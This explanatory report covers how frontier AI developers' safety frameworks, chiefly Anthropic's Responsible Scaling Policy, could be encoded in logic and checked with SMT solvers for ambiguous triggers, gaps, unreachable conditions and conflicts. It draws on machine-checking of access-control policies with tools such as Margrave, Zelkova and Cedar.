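# Formalizing frontier AI safety commitments to detect gaps and contradictions

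## Frontier safety commitments and what it means to formalize them

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other companies publish one, each under its own title. The frameworks are written in ordinary prose, and their central commitments say that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company will take a certain precaution. Formalizing a framework means rewriting these commitments in a logical language with exact rules of meaning, so that a program can work out what they together require in any situation. Engineers already formalize other rule sets, such as the rules for who may open which files on a network. The aim is to find faults that a careful reader misses, such as a situation that no rule covers or two promises that the company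 cannot both keep.

### If-then commitments

In September 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a primer on these conditional promises, which it calls "if-then commitments". Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place and will delay deployment or development if they aren't ready.

In the primer's main example, the "if" part is a model's ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The "then" part is that the developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse.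 A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even store such a model until it can.

Part of the appeal is political, because someone who thinks the capability is a year away and someone who thinks it will never come can sign the same commitment. It requires almost nothing of them until the condition is met. But it is hard to tell when that has happened. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would be to give novices a laboratory and a model and see whether they produce a weapon. Developers use easier tests instead, such as questions about biology, and may leave a buffer by acting when a test suggests that the capability is near. So a commitment's trigger, the condition that brings it into force, is often a test result or someone's interpretation of it, which may not match what the model can do.

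METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that September. The first RSP tied capability levels to required mitigations, which it called AI Safety Levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause if it could not implement adequate mitigations before reaching the next level.

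At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which each would publish its own framework. Four more have joined since. The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve, according to an International AI Safety Report update summarised in MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the latest full count, lists twelve as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also counts twelve. By December 2025, six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published nothing, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.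 IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices.

These texts change often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the RSP, five of them in 2026, including a complete rewrite in February. In November, the newest version listed in METR's index, *Published company policies*, was still version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

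### What a framework contains

METR breaks the frameworks down into nine common elements. For formalization, these reduce to five parts: a threshold, an evaluation of whether a model has reached it, a safeguard, a decision-maker, and a duty to report. The table lists METR's counts alongside clauses from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Part | How many of the twelve frameworks have it | Example from the RSP, version 3.4 |
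|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 9 | Anthropic determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research |
| Evaluation | 9 set out its timing; 7 aim to draw out a model's full capabilities | Capability and alignment evaluations for each model that a Risk Report covers |
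| Safeguard | 12 for deployment; 11 against theft of the weights | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls, security measures |
| Decision-maker | 12 (METR counts this together with reporting, as "accountability") | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff in charge of the policy |
| Reporting | 12 (as above) | A public Risk Report every three to six months |

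A framework can have all the parts of a commitment without connecting them. The Carnegie Endowment noted that Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had thresholds and mitigations but left the company to decide case by case which mitigation went with which threshold. The framework therefore stated conditions without settling what would follow from them. METR found no capability threshold in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, although Naver's has conditions for halting deployment and NVIDIA's for halting development.

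The statements in a framework also bind the company to different degrees, and a check that treats them all alike will go wrong. Anthropic is fairly explicit about these differences. Its promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months is a full commitment. If seven months pass without a report, Anthropic has broken the promise, and anyone can tell.

The targets in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap rank below that, and are "not hard commitments but rather public goals". In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its restrictions) at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding them. It rated its confidence as "moderate". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October 2026. Missing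 the deadline would not have broken a commitment, but the company would have had to discuss the failure in a Risk Report.

The weakest statements are recommendations to the whole industry. For example, Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, every frontier developer should be able to make a strong argument that even a team backed by a top-tier state could not do much more harm by stealing its model. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, but in an appendix it turns some of them into conditional commitments. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model over the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong safety argument like those it recommends and will delay development and deployment as needed.

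The verb alone is not enough to sort a sentence into one of these grades. The jailbreak goal also appears in the policy's main table, where it follows the words "We will" in a column headed as the company's plan. According to a footnote, the column only summarises commitments from elsewhere. So the same item reads as a promise in one place and as a moderately confident goal in another, and whoever encodes the policy has to trace it to its source to learn how binding it is.

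### Enough logic to read an encoding

An encoding is a version of a policy text written in a formal language, using variables and predicates. A variable is a named quantity whose value can vary, such as a model's score on a test. A predicate is a statement about named things that is either true or false in a given situation, such as "the company has deployed model *m*". The words "and", "or", "not" and "if" combine predicates into longer formulas, and "for all" extends a statement about one model to every model. "A or B" is also true when both A and B are true. "If A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so a promise whose condition is never met counts as kept.

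A state gives every variable a value, so it completely describes one possible situation. A formula is satisfiable if at least one state makes it true. A solver is a program that searches for such a state and either returns one or proves that none exists. For policies with scores and deadlines, the solver must also handle numbers. This is called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021) defines as reasoning about whether formulas that combine logic with theories such as arithmetic are satisfiable. Z3 is a widely used SMT solver.

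Suppose a company has a single test for weapons capability, with whole-number scores from 0 to 100, and adopts this invented commitment:

1. If a model scores below 40, we will repeat the test every six months.
2. If a model scores above 60, we will deploy it only with safeguards in place.
3. If a model scores above 80, we will not deploy it.

With an arrow for "if … then", the encoding reads, for all models *m*:

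1. score(*m*) < 40 → retested(*m*)
2. score(*m*) > 60 → (deployed(*m*) → safeguarded(*m*))
3. score(*m*) > 80 → not deployed(*m*)

One can first check whether the company could ever keep all three lines at once. The solver returns "satisfiable" and gives an example state, such as a model with a score of 10 that the company retests and has not deployed. This result shows little, because a single harmless state is enough to produce it.

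It is more useful to ask whether the lines guarantee something, such as that no model with a score above 60 is deployed without safeguards. A solver can check this if it is given the three lines plus the opposite of the guarantee, which is a deployed model that scores above 60 and has no safeguards. The solver returns "unsatisfiable" because line 2 rules out every such state, so the guarantee holds. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) applies the same procedure to a set of security rules. There, a "satisfiable" result comes with a counterexample, a concrete case that violates the property and can be replayed against the rules. An "unsatisfiable" result proves that the property holds, but only for the range of inputs the encoding declares, which in that paper is control strengths from 0 to 3.

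Now ask whether some score escapes all three lines, so that it is not below 40, not above 60 and not above 80. The solver returns "satisfiable" and might offer this state:

- score = 50
- deployed = true
- safeguarded = false
- retested = false

The company could release this model with no safeguards and never test it again without violating its commitments, even though it must retest a model that scores 10. Any score from 40 to 60 would have worked as the counterexample. If line 2 started at "40 or above" instead, the same query would return "unsatisfiable".

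A person could have spotted this by eye. The toy example has 101 possible scores and three yes-or-no variables, which makes 808 states for any one model. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), which uses a solver to check blockchain transactions by AI agents, acknowledges that a hand-written case analysis would also decide its own small policy. It uses a solver anyway because nobody then has to redo the case analysis whenever the policy changes, and because a failed check comes with a specific example that a person can act on. Both reasons apply well to company frameworks. Checking by hand also gets harder as a framework grows, because each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, and thirty of them make more than a billion.

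Solvers can also distinguish commitments from goals, at least roughly. The planning work that supplied the definition of SMT uses a variant with "hard" clauses, which must hold, and "soft" clauses, which the solver satisfies whenever it can. A company's commitments could be encoded as hard clauses and its public goals as soft ones. The encoding would omit recommendations to the industry, except where a conditional commitment includes them.

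### Four defects

An *ambiguous trigger* is a condition that competent readers could judge differently in the same situation. If line 2 of the toy example began "If a model poses significant risk", two employees with the same score sheet could disagree about whether it applied. Solvers don't detect this ambiguity, but the person writing the encoding runs into it because they have to define "significant risk" and the text doesn't say what it means.

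A *gap* is a possible state in which the policy imposes no duty although its purpose seems to call for one, as with the toy model that scores 50. The solver finds the states without duties, and a human reader must judge which of them are gaps. Most are harmless, since a policy on catastrophic risk should not cover a spelling checker, for example.

An *unreachable condition* is a trigger that no possible state satisfies. For example, a fourth line for models scoring above 100 on a test whose maximum score is 100 would look like an extra protection but never apply.

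A *conflict* is a possible state in which the company cannot fulfil all the duties in force. Suppose the toy company also promises to keep every model it has deployed available for a year, and a repeat test six months after release gives a score of 85. Line 3 now forbids what the new promise requires. Checking only whether all the lines can hold together would miss this conflict, because many states without such a model satisfy them. To find it, the query has to include the facts that cause it, here the earlier deployment and the new score, and test whether any choice open to the company then keeps every promise.

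Of the four, ambiguity is the easiest to document in real frameworks, because Anthropic has reported cases in its own. When it reviewed its first year under the RSP in October 2024, it found that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month interval ended. It then lengthened the interval to six months and clarified what it called an ambiguous definition of the interval. In April 2026 it reworded the threshold for automated research after readers pointed out that it could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity. Those are very different conditions, because doubling productivity need not double the pace of progress.

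The reworded threshold still leaves a great deal to judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from early November, METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) reports that a few days later Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the automated-research threshold, based on what it expects from future models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its newest model that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's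 research is heading. An encoder would need a separate variable for each, although the prose uses the word "threshold" for both. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, also finds that the updated frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority.

### Why the wording now matters more

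When frameworks were purely voluntary, a company could rewrite any sentence of its own that it found unclear. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that some laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, now require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, while the EU's Code of Practice offers a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Under laws like SB 53, whether a company has broken the law can depend on whether a trigger in its framework has fired, and the company and its regulator may have opposite reasons for preferring one reading. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California still faces as implementation begins.

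Not every published framework is the legally relevant text. Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53, and the RSP refers readers to such documents wherever legal requirements differ from its own. Checking whether a company broke the law may therefore require different source texts from checking whether it broke its public promises.

### Existing formalizations

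Limited literature searches found no study that encodes a company's whole framework in logic and reports the defects found, though one may exist. They did find related work from 2026 that applies the same tools to other rules about AI. *MANTRA* (2026) translates compliance rules for AI agents that use software tools into SMT formulas and uses Z3 to search for sequences of actions that expose inconsistencies. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) comes closer to the defects above. It encodes rules for judging a chatbot's answers and uses Z3 to check whether any two rules that lead to different verdicts could apply to the same case. It also tests for unreachable conditions by checking that each rule can apply to at least one case. According to the paper, neither check establishes that the rules are correct in meaning or that they cover every case.

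Company frameworks are harder to formalize than either of these. The answer-judging rules use ten attributes, nine of them yes-or-no values, whereas the RSP's threshold for automated research depends on what Anthropic "determines", "observes" or "expects". Any encoding of such a clause is an interpretation that the company that wrote it may not share.

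## How access-control policies are checked by machine

An access-control policy determines who may do what in a computer system, such as which employees can open the payroll file. Researchers have checked these policies by machine for two decades, according to *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026), and Amazon now does it millions of times a day. This work is a natural model for checking safety frameworks, since access-control policies and safety frameworks both consist largely of conditional rules that can overlap or leave cases out.

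### Requests, rules and overlaps

A checking program treats a policy as a function. The input is a request, which specifies who wants to take what action on which resource, and in what circumstances. The output is "permit", "deny" or "no rule applies". Much of the research uses XACML, a standard language for writing such policies. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (Shen, 2023) reports that few organisations use XACML today, partly because its policies are complex and hard to maintain. However, its way of handling overlapping rules is still a good introduction to the problem.

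Take an invented policy with two rules:

1. Engineers may read logs.
2. Contractors may not read logs.

A contractor who works as an engineer falls under both rules, and an auditor who is neither falls under none. For the overlap, XACML requires the policy's author to choose a combining algorithm, a rule about which rule wins. Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005), in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*, describe three of them. Under "permit-overrides" any permit wins, under "deny-overrides" any deny wins, and under "first-applicable" the earliest matching rule in the list wins. When someone asks to read a log, the results are:

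| Who asks | Permit-overrides | Deny-overrides | First-applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, not a contractor | permit | permit | permit |
| Contractor, not an engineer | deny | deny | deny |
| Both | permit | deny | permit |
| Neither (the auditor) | no rule applies | no rule applies | no rule applies |

Suppose the company wants to know whether there is any request by a contractor that the policy permits. Under deny-overrides, the policy permits a request *r* if rule 1 matches it and rule 2 does not:

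permitted(*r*) = engineer(*r*) and readsLog(*r*) and not (contractor(*r*) and readsLog(*r*))

The query is then:

contractor(*r*) and permitted(*r*)

The solver returns "unsatisfiable" because the query requires a contractor who reads a log, and the last part of the definition excludes this case. Under permit-overrides, the definition omits that part, so the solver returns a request in which contractor, engineer and readsLog are all true.

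The company could also get "unsatisfiable" by adding the assumption that no contractor is an engineer. The answer would then hold under all three algorithms, but hiring a single engineer as a contractor would make the assumption false.

No combining algorithm helps the auditor, because there are no matching rules to combine. Most modern systems refuse any request that no rule permits.

### Margrave: decision diagrams and change-impact analysis

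Fisler and colleagues built Margrave, an early tool for checking XACML policies. It turns a policy into a decision diagram, which is a chart of yes-or-no questions leading from any request to its answer. For the log policy under deny-overrides, the chart could be:

- Is the resource a log? If not, no rule applies.
- Is the action reading? If not, no rule applies.
- Is the person a contractor? If so, deny.
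- Is the person an engineer? If so, permit. If not, no rule applies.

These four questions replace a table of sixteen rows. The diagram skips questions that can no longer affect the answer and stores identical parts only once. In the worst case its size still grows exponentially with the number of variables, but in practice it often grows much more slowly.

The paper's main example is a grading policy loosely based on Brown University's. Students may receive final grades, faculty may assign them, and nobody should be able to do both. Margrave found that a student could break this last requirement by asking to receive a grade and assign one in the same request. XACML lets a request name two actions, and the policy would permit both because one was allowed. After the researchers limited each request to one action, Margrave found a second violation, in which a faculty member was also a student.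 They excluded that case too, and the requirement held.

It failed again when a new rule gave teaching assistants the same rights as faculty, because the assistants are also students. After the researchers fixed that, the university let faculty members' relatives take courses, and Margrave found another counterexample, a professor married to another professor, who could therefore enroll as a student. Each rule looks reasonable when read alone. The failures involve people who hold two roles, and an author who pictures one typical person per rule will tend to overlook them.

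All of these checks need someone to write down the requirement first. Shen considers this a serious practical weakness, because it takes a lot of effort and a deep knowledge of the system. Margrave's other function, change-impact analysis, needs no written requirement. It takes two versions of a policy and computes every request whose answer differs between them. To do this, Margrave merges the two versions' diagrams into one, whose endpoints are pairs of answers such as "no rule applied before, permitted now".

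Comparing the grading policy before and after the careless rule about teaching assistants shows eight kinds of request that only the new version permits. Four of them involve final grades. An administrator who only meant to let assistants handle internal grades would see the mistake, even if nobody had written a rule about final grades. Safety frameworks also go through many versions, so the technique could be useful for them.

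A later version of the tool, documented in Racket's *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis*, lets users write the comparison as a formula:

(permitted₁(*r*) and not permitted₂(*r*)) or (permitted₂(*r*) and not permitted₁(*r*))

Given two versions of a conference's reviewing policy, the checker returns a case in which someone who is both an author and a reviewer reads a paper they were assigned despite a conflict of interest.

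Fisler and colleagues also tried Margrave on the policy of Continue, a program that had already managed paper reviewing for several conferences. The policy needed 50 yes-or-no variables, which allow more than a quadrillion combinations, but its diagram had only 1,268 nodes. Margrave checked twelve requirements and reported some violations. Some came from how the researchers had modelled the policy, while others looked like real bugs. A counterexample shows that an encoding conflicts with a requirement, but a person still has to work out whether the policy, the encoding or the requirement is wrong.

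### Zelkova: comparing how much two policies permit

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, write their own policies for the data they store there. In 2018 Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, presented Zelkova, the tool AWS built to check these policies. AWS refuses requests by default. An "allow" statement lifts the refusal, and a "deny" statement overrides any "allow". A whole policy therefore translates into:

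(allow₁ or allow₂ or …) and not (deny₁ or deny₂ or …)

Each policy statement becomes a formula about the person or program making the request, the action, the resource and any conditions, such as a range of network addresses.

The paper illustrates this with two policies for a university course. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. If every request is a request to read, the encodings are:

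- X: (person = student and file = exam) or (person = assistant and (file = exam or file = answers))
- Y: file is in the course folder and not (person = student and file = answers)

To find out whether Y permits everything that X permits, Zelkova looks for a request that satisfies "X and not Y". No such request exists, so Y does. The reverse query, "Y and not X", has many solutions, including a student reading the class roster and a stranger reading the answers, because Y keeps the answers from students but opens the folder to the whole internet. With these two queries, Zelkova can classify any pair of policies as equivalent, one more permissive than the other, or incomparable, meaning that each permits something the other refuses.

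Users can also write their requirements as policies, so they don't have to learn a second language. Suppose the university wants people to read course files only from its own network. It writes a boundary policy that allows reading from that network and allows every other action from anywhere. Zelkova then checks that the real policy is no more permissive than the boundary.

In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants a message queue to accept messages from only one source, but writes a condition that amounts to "if the request names a source, it must be this one". A request that names no source satisfies the condition, so anyone can send messages, and Zelkova correctly flags the queue as public. Similarly, a safety commitment that begins "if our evaluation shows" is satisfied when nobody runs the evaluation.

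Checking whether a policy gives the public access also requires a definition of "public". *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) describes the one AWS uses. A normal policy names a small number of trusted accounts, networks or users, and AWS treats access beyond them as public. But a single trusted office can have many network addresses, so treating each address as a separate trusted party would make harmless policies look public. AWS therefore sets a threshold number of addresses and treats access from more than that as public. Somebody could argue for a different threshold, but once AWS has fixed one, every policy gets a definite answer.

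### Several policies at once

Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, although several often apply to the same request. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows why checking them separately can give the wrong answer. In its example, an identity called Ace in account 111 requests photos that belong to account 222. The photo store's policy grants access to account 111 as a whole, and a policy inside account 111 grants it to Ace. AWS allows the request because account 111 has passed its access on to Ace. But the photo store's policy doesn't name Ace, so a separate check of that policy returns a refusal, and requiring both policies to allow the request would wrongly reject it.

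IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer models delegation explicitly and still uses Zelkova for the individual policies. Companies also spread their safety commitments over several documents. Anthropic has its RSP, a roadmap and a separate compliance framework, and encoding only one of these could mislead in the same way as analyzing one access policy alone.

Barnett's team tested the model on about 1,500 cases, comparing its answers with those of the code that makes AWS's real decisions and those of a program the team had written from AWS's public documentation. The model matched the real code every time. The program written from the documentation got two edge cases wrong, and AWS has since changed the documentation. People who encode a safety framework can't run this kind of test, because they have only the prose and no running code to show which reading is right.

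Even a correct model of permissions leaves some security questions open. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) examines where information can travel under a policy in networks of connected devices. According to the paper, earlier solver-based tools only determined which permissions each policy granted.

### Cedar: a language designed for analysis

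Zelkova was built to analyse an existing policy language. AWS designed a newer language, Cedar, from the start so that a solver could analyse it. Cedar omits features such as general loops because more expressive languages are harder to analyse precisely (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024).

A Cedar user can write a schema, which lists the kinds of people and things in the system, their attributes, and the actions that apply to each. A validator checks every rule against the schema. It catches references to attributes that don't exist and warns about some rules that can never be true. These checks matter because Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024), so a prohibition with a mistake in it could have no effect.

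Cedar's translation into logic is sound, meaning that when the analysis reports that two policies are equivalent, they are. It is also complete, meaning that every difference the analysis reports could really occur. Completeness was harder to achieve. Cedar lets teams belong to other teams but forbids two teams from each belonging to the other. A naive encoding leaves out this restriction, so the solver can report problems that can't happen. A general formula excluding such loops could leave the solver running without an answer, so Cutler and colleagues exclude them only among the people and things that the policies being analyzed refer to.

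Cedar's developers also used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove basic facts about the language, such as that a prohibition always overrides a permission. Writing the proofs exposed several bugs in Cedar's design.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents an open-source toolkit that checks a single set of policies for faults. It finds permissions that can never apply because their conditions contradict each other, which is the same defect as an unreachable trigger in a safety framework. It also finds permissions that another permission already covers, permissions that a prohibition completely overrides, and sets of policies that refuse every request of a certain type.

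The announcement includes an example of comparing two versions of a policy. A photo-sharing app lets people view their own photos and any image file that isn't private. A developer splits this rule into three to make it easier to read: owners may view their photos, anyone may view image files, and nobody may view private files. The toolkit reports that the new version is less permissive, because the third rule overrides the first and owners can no longer see their own private photos. If the developer instead makes privacy an exception to the second rule, the toolkit reports that the two versions are equivalent. Someone rewording a safety framework for clarity could easily make the same mistake, and would have no tool to catch it.

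### Speed and use

These checks are fast enough to run every time someone edits a policy. The figures below come from different tasks and machines, so they can't be used to rank the tools.

| Tool | What the researchers measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Margrave, 2005 | One requirement on the 50-variable conference policy | Under a millisecond, after about 2 seconds to load the policy |
| Margrave, 2005 | Comparison of two versions of that policy | 2 milliseconds |
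| Zelkova, 2018 | One million randomly chosen questions | 99% within 160 milliseconds |
| Cedar, 2024 | Questions about three example applications | 75.1 milliseconds on average |
| IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, 2025 | One million requests | Median 182 milliseconds, 99% within 349 |

Some questions are much harder because AWS policies can contain wildcards, symbols that stand for any text. Wildcards put Zelkova's problem in a class for which no known method is always fast. Zelkova runs several solvers side by side and takes the first answer. If none arrives in time, it returns "unknown". In 2018 Backes and colleagues reported between a few million and tens of millions of calls to Zelkova a day. Zelkova labelled customers' storage as public or not public and regularly scanned AWS's own accounts for unsafe settings.

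The newer multi-policy tool handles about two million requests a week, according to Barnett and colleagues. One team at Amazon uses it to list everyone who could reach sensitive customer data. Another runs it before changing an organisation-wide policy, to check that the change won't allow forbidden access or block access that applications need. Cedar is now a project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source software, and AWS counts about 1.17 million downloads.

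At least one company outside Amazon has built its own checker. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes a system based on the solver Z3, which Stedi uses to show that its employees can't access customers' data.

The conference talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* builds a simplified version of Zelkova, then argues that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for checking access-control policies. The usual alternative is a program that searches for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard where a name should be. Backes and colleagues object that pattern searches don't fully account for what a policy means. Their objection is probably right for large policies that many people edit. The talk's argument is stronger for a policy of ten rules, and a safety framework may have few enough rules for a patient reader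 to check them all. Even so, people may not notice an error. Shen points out that nobody complains about a policy that permits too much, because everything appears to work. Capital One found its 2019 data breach four months after the original configuration error.

### Checking a policy before it is finished

All of these tools require a complete policy. *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (Gheorghiu, 2026) examines what can be guaranteed while some decisions are still open. In the paper's example, Alice, Bob or Carol will chair a conference, and the organisers want to be sure in advance that whoever gets the job won't be able to review a certain paper.

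Gheorghiu calls a property robust if it holds in every extension of the policy, where an extension keeps all the existing rules and may add any number of new ones. If the property follows from each of the three possible appointments, the organisers can rely on it before they choose. If Dave later becomes a candidate, they only have to check Dave. There are infinitely many extensions, but Gheorghiu proves that a computer can check them all by searching for a single proof that uses fresh symbols in place of whatever is still unknown.

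Prohibitions need a stronger definition than the absence of permission, because a later rule might let Alice review her own paper even if no current rule does. A robust prohibition therefore requires that any extension of the policy that permits the review would make the whole policy incoherent, meaning that every statement would follow from it.

An SMT solver can already cover three named candidates if the encoding leaves the choice of chair open, so the larger gain is in covering rules that nobody has written yet. This would suit safety frameworks, which often postpone decisions. For example, Google DeepMind's 2024 framework left the company to choose mitigations case by case, and an analyst could ask what the framework guaranteed regardless of that choice. But Gheorghiu's guarantees hold only until someone withdraws a rule. Anthropic rewrote its whole RSP in February 2026, so a guarantee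 proved for the old text would not have carried over.

### Which of this carries over to safety frameworks

Machine checking works well for access control because the policies use a fixed vocabulary, rely on attributes that a machine can read, give a decision for every request, and are enforced by the system that holds them. Safety frameworks partly have the first two properties and mostly lack the last two.

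A Cedar schema fixes the vocabulary by listing every type of person, thing and action in advance. Margrave's analysis similarly assumes that every value an attribute can take is known. Someone encoding a safety framework can list the specific capabilities and safeguards it names, but the prose may use one word for two things, as Anthropic did with "threshold". The list may also be incomplete. If a model develops a dangerous capability that nobody listed, even a thorough search by the solver will not cover it.

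Each request to AWS includes the account, the network address and other details in machine-readable form. A few of the facts in a safety framework are also machine-readable, such as the date of the last Risk Report or a model's score on a test, but the most important ones usually aren't. For example, no database records whether a model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost. AWS's definition of "public" shows that a company can replace a vague word with a number when it has something relevant to count.

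Access-control systems can decide every request because they have a default answer and a rule for settling overlaps. A company's plan to release a model can be written as a request, with the company as the requester, deployment as the action and the model as the resource. But AWS refuses any request that no rule permits, whereas a developer may do anything that its framework doesn't forbid. An oversight in a framework therefore lets a release go ahead, while an oversight in a cloud policy tends to lock out someone who should have access and who will complain. The common elements that METR found in the frameworks also don't include a rule for settling overlaps. Some commitments can't be written as requests. For example, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on time whether or not anyone requests it, and Fisler and colleagues note that Margrave doesn't track obligations.

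The biggest difference between access-control policies and safety frameworks is enforcement. The AWS system that evaluates a policy also blocks the requests that the policy refuses. So if a solver proves that a policy lets no stranger read a file, and the encoding is accurate, no stranger will get the file through that system. But if a solver proves that a framework never allows the release of a certain model without safeguards, the company can still release it without them. The proof only establishes that the release would break the company's commitment, or possibly the law. A company's internal rules about which employees and programs can copy a model's weights are an exception, because they are themselves access-control policies. If the company writes them in a language like Cedar, it can check them with existing tools.

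## Turning trigger conditions into defined variables

To check a policy, Cedar needs a schema listing the kinds of people and things the rules mention. Safety frameworks don't come with one, so whoever encodes a framework has to build it from the prose. Most of the difficulty is in the triggers. For each trigger, the encoder lists the nouns and comparisons, works out what kind of value each one stands for, and notes who decides whether the trigger is met. The encodings below are illustrative readings of Anthropic's text, not Anthropic's own.

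### Types and deciders

A variable's type is the kind of value it can take, such as a number, a date, a model or a company. Types rule out meaningless comparisons, such as one between a date and a model.

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is a good first example, because footnotes in version 3.4 of the RSP supply many of the values. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to develop and deploy such a weapon, when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. An encoder could type the parts like this:

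- "Well-resourced team": a group of people, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes
- "Small number": a whole number, for example in the hundreds
- "Otherwise": a baseline for comparison, for example a world with only the best AI models of 2023
- The harm that the weapon could do: a quantity, at least comparable to the harm from COVID-19

The remaining word to define is "could". Nobody can look up whether the team would succeed, so someone has to decide based on the evidence. This makes it a judgement predicate, meaning one whose truth depends on someone's decision. The encoding keeps it as a yes-or-no variable and records who decides its value. A solver can work out what follows from either value, but it can't determine the value itself.

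Anthropic considers the threshold for automated research met "if we determine that" one of two things is true, so the trigger depends on Anthropic's determination rather than on the fact itself. The encoding also needs separate variables for the determination and the fact, because the pace of progress could double without anyone at Anthropic concluding that it had. This has probably happened on a smaller scale. According to Zinner, Anthropic acknowledged in its November 2026 share prospectus that it had "in the past not identified" a significant acceleration until afterwards.

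It is also unclear who "we" refers to. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, and the officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. An encoder could reasonably name these two as the deciders for the threshold, but the policy doesn't explicitly name them as such.

The table splits the automated-research threshold in version 3.4 into its parts.

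| Part of the threshold | Type | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers | Yes or no, for the models together | Anthropic's judgement |
| They could do so at competitive cost | A ratio of costs, within a factor of 5 | A calculation, once someone chooses which costs to count |
| The actual pace of AI progress | A yearly rate | A measurement if Anthropic "observes" it, a forecast if Anthropic "expects" it |
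| The pace without significant AI contributions to research | A yearly rate | An estimate of something that did not happen |
| The fastest past pace without such contributions | A yearly rate, over at least three model generations | Records, once someone chooses which periods count |
| Automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling | Yes or no | Anthropic's judgement |
| The trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration | Yes or no | Anthropic's judgement |

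With a short name for each part, the threshold becomes:

- thresholdMet = (replacesStaff and costRatio ≤ 5) or (doubled and dueToAI and likelyToGrow)
- doubled = pace ≥ 2 × paceWithoutAI and pace ≥ 2 × fastestPastPace

The formula looks exact, but every name in it depends on a judgement or on a choice about what to count.

### Testing two readings

Typing alone doesn't reveal every ambiguity. Two readers can agree that the pace of progress is a yearly rate and still have different rates in mind. To find out whether the difference matters, the encoder writes each reading as its own formula and asks the solver for a state in which only one of them is true:

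(reading₁ and not reading₂) or (reading₂ and not reading₁)

Margrave uses the same formula to compare two versions of a policy. Here the formula compares two interpretations of one sentence. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the readers disagree only about wording, and the encoder can use either reading. If it returns a state where the readings differ, the encoder can ask the company whether that state would meet the threshold.

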